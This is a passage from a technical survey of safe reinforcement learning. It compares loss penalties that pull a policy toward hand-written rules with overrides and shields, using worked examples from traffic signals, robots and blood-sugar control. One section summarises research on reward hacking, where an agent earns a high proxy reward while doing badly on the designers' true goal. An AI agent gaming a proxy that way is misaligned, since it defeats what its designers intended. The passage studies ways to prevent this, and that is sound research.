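A second mechanism determines which policy acts while the student gathers experience. The student starts every episode, and after the first unsafe event the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The program then reweights the guide's samples because they come from a different policy.

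Yang, Simão and colleagues tested SaGui on three navigation tasks in Safety Gym with ten random seeds. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the real task. The only other method to do so learned from an expert at that same task. Soft actor-critic with a multiplier but no guide broke the limit early in training in all three tasks, and in the hardest one it never became safe.

The student learned the task faster with the adaptive weight than with a constant or linearly decreasing one, but it was equally safe with all three. The guide's takeovers kept the student safe early in training, since a student that gathered all the experience itself broke the limit at first. But a takeover that happens only after an unsafe event can't enforce a rule that permits no violations.

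Reducing the weight of a hand-written rule on a fixed schedule is dangerous. In the two-action example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raises violations from 2.7 to 99.6 per cent, and a fixed schedule would not adjust in response. SaGui's weight would rise again. If the reward keeps favouring unsafe actions, the multiplier should settle above zero, which protects the safety limit but also permanently pulls the policy towards a guide that does not take the task into account.

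### A weight for each state

A single λ treats familiar and unfamiliar situations alike. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, let the weight vary between them. Their method, RL-AR, combines a soft actor-critic agent with a model predictive controller. The controller uses an estimated model of the system to plan several steps ahead within safety limits, carries out the first step and plans again. A small network, the focus module, outputs a number β(s) between 0 and 1, and the system takes the action

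a = β(s)·a_controller + (1 − β(s))·a_agent

If the controller proposes 2 units of insulin, the agent proposes 6 and β is 0.9, the patient gets 2.4. Tian and colleagues show that this average is the same, in expectation, as penalising the distance from the controller's action with a weight of

λ(s) = β(s)/(1 − β(s))

A β of 0.99 corresponds to a weight of 99, and a β of 0.5 to a weight of 1. Before training, the program sets β close to 1 in every state. After each update of the critic and the actor, it adjusts β to raise the critic's estimate for the combined action. Frequently visited states influence these adjustments more, so β tends to stay high in rarely visited ones.

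In simulations of two blood-sugar problems, a chemical reactor and a pole on a cart, RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes over five random seeds. Soft actor-critic alone failed in 19 to 99 of them, depending on the task. The controller alone had no failures either, so the safety came from the controller, and RL-AR improved the return while keeping that safety. Its final return was about the same as soft actor-critic's on the cart and higher on the other three tasks.

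The protection is limited by the accuracy of the controller's model. In the simpler blood-sugar task, failures appeared once two of the patient's parameters fell to three eighths of their estimated values or less. The controller caused all of these failures because its model was wrong, and the system recovered once the agent learned to correct the controller.

Like RUBICON, RL-AR handles dangers poorly when the reward omits them, because its focus module also relies on the critic's estimate of reward. Tian and colleagues prove that β goes to zero once the agent has found the policy with the highest return, even if that policy breaks a safety rule.

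Qu and colleagues avoid this by taking the weight from a separate judgment of danger. A vision-language model takes a driving scene and the car's speed and outputs a safety score between 0 and 1. Training starts from recorded data, and the policy update has the exponential form from the start of this section. The lower the score, the less reward changes the policy. If such a score multiplied Q/λ, then at λ = 0.2 a score of 0.2 would reduce violations in the two-action example from 60 to 2.7 per cent. The score still has to be accurate. A written rule that names the dangerous states could set the weight instead, and people could check that rule.

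### A penalty that is flat inside a safe region

In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) object to using any weight to trade safety against performance, which they find counter-intuitive for critical applications. Like the threshold penalty for the power grid, the penalty they prefer is zero inside a safe region, and it is large outside that region.

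Safe, for them, means close to the actions in recorded data. They fit a bell curve to those actions in each state. For a single action variable that lies z standard deviations from the recorded mean, the penalty is

α_s·max( 0, δ − exp(−z²/2) )

With δ = 0.5, the agent receives no penalty within 1.18 standard deviations. Outside that range the penalty rises but never exceeds 0.5·α_s, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it, and someone still has to choose α_s. The penalty's slope also shrinks with distance and is about 200 times smaller at four standard deviations than at two, so the penalty does little to move a distant agent back toward the range.

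On a simulated industrial plant, operating costs fell from 234 in the recorded data to about 200 after one round of training and 197 after three. Najib and colleagues did not count violations or compare the flat penalty with a weighted one on the same data.

For a written rule, a designer could apply the same idea to the total probability of forbidden actions:

λ·max( 0, π(forbidden) − ε )

If breaking the rule is worth 1 more than obeying it, any λ above 1 makes the best policy give the forbidden action a probability of exactly ε. Weights of 1.5 and 15 lead to the same policy, and neither affects the agent's choice among allowed actions. The weight only has to be large enough, so it is easier to find than with reverse KL, where every change in λ changes the policy. A weight of 1.5 would still be too small at the busy junction, where breaking the rule is worth 5 more, and the agent would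 break it every time.

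## Does staying close to the rules make an agent safe?

A KL penalty brings the agent's policy closer to the rule target. Whether that makes the agent safe depends on four further claims:

1. The rules forbid the actions that are dangerous.
2. A policy close to the rule target gives forbidden actions very little probability.
3. An agent that rarely takes a forbidden action at any one step also rarely takes one in a whole run.
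4. A policy that is close to the target in training stays close to it in new situations.

A better penalty weight helps with the second claim, but it can't make up for a missing rule or guarantee what a network will do in a state it wasn't trained on.

### Dangers several steps away

A rule that checks one action at a time can miss a danger that takes several steps to develop. Nikonova and colleagues put such rules into an override called safe epsilon-greedy, which replaces a forbidden action with a random allowed one. The stricter version checks every move, so the agent cannot ignore a rule, and the remaining deaths must come from gaps in the rules or from situations with no allowed action.

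The override reduced deaths during training in all five games tested, a small road-crossing game and four Atari games, but it did not eliminate them, and in some games the drop was modest. In Ms-Pacman, the player has to plan several moves ahead to stay out of positions where a ghost will catch it whatever it does. In Freeway, a car can arrive when the player has no time to get out of the way. An agent trained with a loss term on the same rules could match the target perfectly and still end up in these positions.

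Nikonova and colleagues also tried learning the rules. In the road-crossing game, they trained a simple classifier to label states as safe or unsafe and applied it to the state that each action would lead to. The agent learned roughly as well as it did with handwritten rules, but the program needed the next state in advance, which requires a model of the environment.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses one-step rules to assess safety over several steps without such a model. The agent chooses between options, which are sequences of actions that it commits to, such as driving to the next junction on the left. The safety of an option is the probability that every step in it is safe. If an option takes ten steps and each is safe with probability 0.95, the option is safe with probability 0.60.

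A second network, the safety critic, learns this number from experience in the same way that an ordinary critic learns returns. After each step its target is

y = q(s,a)·( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′))·S(s′,o) )

Here q(s,a) is the probability, according to the rules, that the action was safe. β(s′) is the probability that the option ends in the new state, and S(s′,o) is the critic's current estimate for the rest of option o. If the action was safe with probability 0.9, the option is certain to continue, and the critic's estimate for the rest is 0.5, then the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

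Ascari and colleagues use these estimates in a shield, but a designer could also use them to build a graded target for a loss term. The critic covers only the period up to the end of the option, so it can rate a drive to a junction as safe even when the junction has no safe exit.

### How much a small divergence allows

For a target that gives forbidden actions no probability, the forward KL is −ln P plus a ranking term that is never negative, where P is the total probability of the allowed actions. Therefore

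KL(p||π) ≥ −ln P

P ≥ exp(−KL(p||π))

P(forbidden) = 1 − P ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p||π))

At a divergence of 0.1, at most 9.5 per cent of the agent's actions are forbidden ones, and at 0.01, at most 1.0 per cent are. With the rescaled target, the ranking term is zero, so the bound is exact.

The bound is looser if the target has no zeros. Grouping the actions into forbidden and allowed can only lower the divergence between two distributions, so comparing the totals for each group is enough. If a smoothed target gives the forbidden group 1 per cent, an agent with a divergence of 0.01 can still give it 3.1 per cent.

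An agent that always takes its highest-rated action will choose an allowed one if the forbidden actions together have a probability below 1/n, where n is the number of actions, because the top action always has a probability of at least 1/n. With four phases, this holds whenever the divergence is below −ln(1 − ¼), or 0.288. Just above that value, there is no guarantee. At 0.30, for example, the forbidden phase can have a probability of 0.259 and each of the others 0.247, and the agent then picks the forbidden phase every time.

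All this applies to a single state, but training logs usually show an average over a batch. Suppose the crossing-vehicle rule applies in 1 per cent of states and the divergence is zero everywhere else. If the logged average is 0.01, the average divergence in the states where a vehicle is crossing is 1, which allows forbidden actions up to 63 per cent of the time in those states.

Averaging over only those states can still hide a rare failure. If an agent handles 999 of 1,000 such states perfectly but gives the forbidden phase a probability of 99 per cent in the last one, the average divergence is 0.0046. An agent with a risk of 0.46 per cent in every state has the same average. The first agent breaks the rule less often overall, but if the bad state is a cyclist crossing at night, that agent will endanger nearly every such cyclist. A designer should therefore look at the largest divergences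 as well as the mean.

### From one step to a whole run

Suppose the agent takes a forbidden action with a probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, independently of what happened before. The probability of at least one in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

To bring this down to 1 per cent, the probability per step has to be about 1 in 100,000. A traffic signal that makes a decision every five seconds makes 17,280 a day. If a rule applied to every decision, a controller this safe would still break it about once every six days.

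Even a small penalty at each step can leave a high chance of a forbidden action over a long run. With the rescaled target, the probability of an allowed action at each step is exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence at that step. The probability of a run with no forbidden actions is therefore exp(−sum of KL over all steps). If the divergence is 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the sum is 1 and that probability is exp(−1), or about 0.37. A designer who wants no forbidden actions during a run has to watch this sum, which grows with the length of the run even when the average stays tiny.

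Treating violations as independent is a simplification. If they come in bursts of ten at the same overall rate, the probability of at least one in 1,000 steps is only about 10 per cent, but a run with any violations will have ten. Not every violation causes an accident. If one in a hundred does, the chance of an accident in 1,000 independent steps is 1 per cent.

### Penalising the states that a policy reaches

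A forbidden action can also take the agent somewhere it should not be, and the penalty may not reflect what happens there. For example, a robot is in a corridor with a door to a room full of fragile equipment. The rule forbids going through the door, but at each step in the corridor the robot does so with a probability of 1 per cent. Once inside, it can't get out, and nobody has written rules for what to do there. The divergence is therefore 0.01 in the corridor and zero in the room. In a run of 500 steps, the robot spends on average 80 per cent of its time in the room, which a robot that followed the rule would never enter.

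Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for penalising this difference in states directly. Their subject is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward, a stand-in for what its designers want, while doing badly on the true goal. The usual precaution is a penalty that keeps the agent's action probabilities close to those of a base policy that already behaves acceptably. They compare it with a penalty on the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

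μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)·(expected sum over t of γ^t, counting only steps with state s and action a)

Laidlaw and colleagues base their theory on how people choose a proxy reward. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the true goal under that behaviour, so the theory assumes that the proxy and the true reward correlate in the states and actions of the base policy. Training on the proxy can then lead the agent into other states, where the correlation breaks down. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable occupancy penalty gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy. The penalty can be lighter when the correlation is stronger.

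The theorem uses the chi-squared divergence instead of KL:

χ²(μ_π||μ_base) = Σ μ_π(s,a)²/μ_base(s,a) − 1

Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to places the base policy rarely visits. If the base policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time in some region and the new policy spends 10 per cent there, the chi-squared divergence between those shares is 9.8 and the KL divergence is 0.37.

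Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar regulation and the training of a language model from human feedback. In the traffic task, a few autonomous cars try to smooth the flow among human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward is minus the total commuting time. In every task, training on the proxy alone produced a lower true reward than the base policy. They estimated the occupancy penalty by training an extra network to distinguish the new policy's experience from the base policy's.

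The occupancy penalty gave higher true rewards in all of these environments. In some, the penalty on action probabilities was hard to tune, because a weight that prevented reward hacking also tended to prevent improvement. Chi-squared was less sensitive to the weight than KL and often gave a higher true reward.

These experiments measure reward and closeness to an existing policy, so they support the idea for written rules only by analogy. A list of rules provides a target for actions but no distribution over states. To get one, a designer would have to run a controller that obeys the rules and record which states it visits. The penalty would then also discourage safe states that the controller never visits. When people already know that a place is dangerous, as with the robot's room, it is simpler to reduce the reward for every step the agent spends there.

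### Situations the agent has not met before

The penalty changes the network only through the states in the training data, so no bound from training rules out a large error in an unfamiliar state. For example, if there are two actions and the forbidden one's advantage is 7 lower in the training states, its probability there is 0.09 per cent at τ = 1. If an error in an unfamiliar state reduces that gap from 7 to 2, the probability rises to 12 per cent.

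SafeLight's experiments did not test unfamiliar traffic, and the evidence from Rana and colleagues is indirect. They trained robots with a method that blends a learned policy with a cautious hand-written controller, relying more on the controller when the policy is uncertain. They then tested the learned policy with and without the controller.

| Test | Learned policy alone | Policy and controller |
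|---|---|---|
| Navigation score, training environment | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Navigation score, new simulated environment | 0.780 | 0.909 |
| Real office, two routes | Failed on both | Completed both |
| Real robot arm, goals reached | 78.6% | 98.2% |

The navigation score combines success with path length and has a maximum of 1. In the real office, the policy alone drove erratically backwards and collided. Training under the controller's guidance evidently had not taught the network itself to drive cautiously in new places. However, the loss had no KL term, and adding one might have made a difference because a KL term trains the network's own choice of actions.

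Rana and colleagues also trained a separate agent with a KL penalty towards the controller, but they left it out of these tests. During training, this agent had fewer collisions than most of the alternatives. Its final performance on navigation was only 21 per cent better than the controller's, compared with 116 per cent for the blended method, and it failed to learn the arm task. They conclude that a KL penalty offers limited safety guarantees during training and that letting the controller influence the actions directly is more promising.

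### Blocking the action instead

An override avoids several of these problems. If the sensors are right and at least one action is allowed, it blocks every forbidden action, so there is no small chance of a violation that adds up over a long run. It works the same way at the start of training and in states the agent has never seen. It shares only the loss term's first weakness, which is that the rules have gaps.

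Zhang, Gao and colleagues call their version rule-interposing learning. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. The table lists these two with safe epsilon-greedy and probabilistic option shielding.

| Override | Test | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-interposing learning | Grid world with traps | None during training | Much higher than ordinary Q-learning early in training |
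| Safe epsilon-greedy | Five games | Fewer deaths in every game | Higher in every game, for example 3,820 against 2,780 in Ms-Pacman |
| Guardian | Atari games | In Seaquest, a median of 9,634 steps before the first violation, against 4,156 for the best alternative | Highest in all five games compared, for example 3,062 against 2,760 in Seaquest |
| Probabilistic option shielding | Two city maps | On the smaller map, 75 to 99 per cent fewer than with a one-step shield or penalties | Close to the best possible |

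The perfect record in the grid world reflects an easy case, because the rule covers the only danger there is.

In the other tests the override also raised the reward, but Nikonova and colleagues say they chose games in which a player has to stay safe to do well. They accept that the highest possible reward could sometimes require an unsafe action. In a version of the road-crossing game that rewarded only a completed crossing, an agent given an extra penalty for each collision did no better than the agents with an override, or even the agent with no penalty.

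Guardian's figure for the first violation is hard to interpret because the paper's main text doesn't state whether the guard was on in that test. With the guard on and complete rules, there should have been no violations. Either the researchers tested the learned policy alone, which would be encouraging evidence about what the agent had learned, or they counted dangers that the rules didn't cover.

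Guardian also changes the value target to average over allowed actions only. Cai and colleagues removed this change in one set of runs and the whole guard in another. In Qbert, the full system scored 17,464, the version without a guard 13,867, and the guard with the ordinary target 13,478. The ranking was the same in Breakout, but in the other four games the guard with the ordinary target beat no guard. An override seems to lose much of its benefit if the agent's value estimates include actions that the override will block.

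Ascari and colleagues provide the most informative comparison, with ten random seeds and several alternatives. Their agent crosses a simulated city to reach a goal. During school hours, pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The larger map also has a military zone. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous action 30 per cent of the time, regardless of which action it chooses.

This inertia probably explains why a one-step shield still allowed violations there, since the agent could choose to stop and still slide into a pedestrian. A loss term on the chosen action would have the same problem. Option shielding had 98 per cent fewer violations than the one-step shield when the safety critic was trained beforehand, and 75 per cent fewer when the critic was trained alongside the agent. The 98 per cent figure apparently leaves out any violations that happened while gathering data for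 the critic.

On the larger map, the one-step shield had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal, so the low count means little. In tuning runs on that map, agents with a penalty in the reward also failed to reach the goal at each of six penalty sizes. A Lagrangian agent did reach it, but option shielding with the critic trained alongside had 83 per cent fewer violations. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, which favours every method that enforces rules strictly.

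None of these four overrides was compared with a loss term built from the same rules. SafeLight did make that comparison, and the override led to fewer collisions. In two of the three games Yang and colleagues used, the shield was generally safer than the loss term.

### What a loss term can do that an override cannot

The main argument for a loss term is that the agent itself learns to prefer safe actions. An override with a yes/no rule can leave the network's preference for a forbidden action unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why this also happens with continuous actions. If pedestrians must get at least 12 seconds, an override changes a proposal of either 3 or 8 seconds to 12. Both proposals lead to the same return, so the reward doesn't train the network to move from 3 towards 12. The paper calls this action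 aliasing.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that some of their rules became obsolete because the networks had learned to follow them. This is easiest to explain when following the rule also earns reward, as with moving the paddle towards the ball in Breakout. A network is less likely to learn a rule about a danger that the reward doesn't account for, or that the override always prevents the agent from experiencing.

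An agent that has learned to prefer following the rules doesn't need a rule checker after training. This is valuable if the checker relies on information that only a simulator has or takes too long to run in a moving car. If the checker is just a clock and a speed sensor, removing it saves almost nothing. Removing the checker also only works if the preference carries over to new situations, and there is little evidence that it does.

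Supporters can also point out that a loss term tolerates imperfect rules. Suppose a badly written rule forbids the only phase that would clear a long queue, and obeying it adds five minutes of delay. An override would enforce the rule anyway. In the simple Q-learning example for SafeLight, an agent with λ/τ = 2 would break it, because breaking it saves more than 2. But the agent would also break a correct rule that adds the same delay, because the loss contains no information about which rule is wrong. A designer who doubts a particular rule can give it a lower weight in the target and keep the others strict.

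### Using both

A designer can keep the override and add a loss term that teaches the network to need it less. For continuous actions, one such term is the squared distance between the proposed action and the one the override carries out:

L_safety = w·(proposed − executed)²

In the pedestrian example, the extra loss term is 81w for a proposal of 3 seconds and 16w for 8 seconds, so gradient descent now moves the proposal towards 12 seconds.

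Markgraf and colleagues tested this with a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the energy system of a building. They connected the override to training in two ways. The first treats the override as part of the environment, so the agent learns about it only through the returns. The second makes the override the last layer of the policy, so the gradient passes through it. But the executed action is 12 seconds whether the agent proposes 3 or 4, so the gradient is zero exactly where the agent needs correction.

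Some training runs failed to converge when TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that outputs a single definite action, was used with the override as the last layer. Adding the distance term reduced this problem and raised the final reward in all four tasks. The reported results use the best of four weights for each task. The override enforced safety with and without the term, so the term improved only how well the agents learned the task.

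The distance term has no effect once the proposal is allowed, so by itself it brings the policy only to the edge of the safe range. It also depends only on the current step. Markgraf and colleagues therefore tried a separate critic that predicts the discounted sum of future corrections. The critic worked better in three tasks, where safe behaviour and good performance largely coincide. The plain distance term worked better for navigation, where the shortest path runs right beside the obstacles, so the policy does best at the edge of the safe range.

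Passing gradients through the override made training 3 to 12 times slower than treating the override as part of the environment. The simpler method, combined with a penalty in the reward, was a strong alternative, though the best of the slower versions matched or beat it. For a traffic signal with four phases, the semantic loss would add negligible computation because it needs only the probabilities that the network already outputs before the override acts.

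Keeping both also lets operators measure how often the override steps in. If it stepped in once in 10,000 decisions at the end of training and now steps in once in 100, the traffic is probably unlike the signal's training data.
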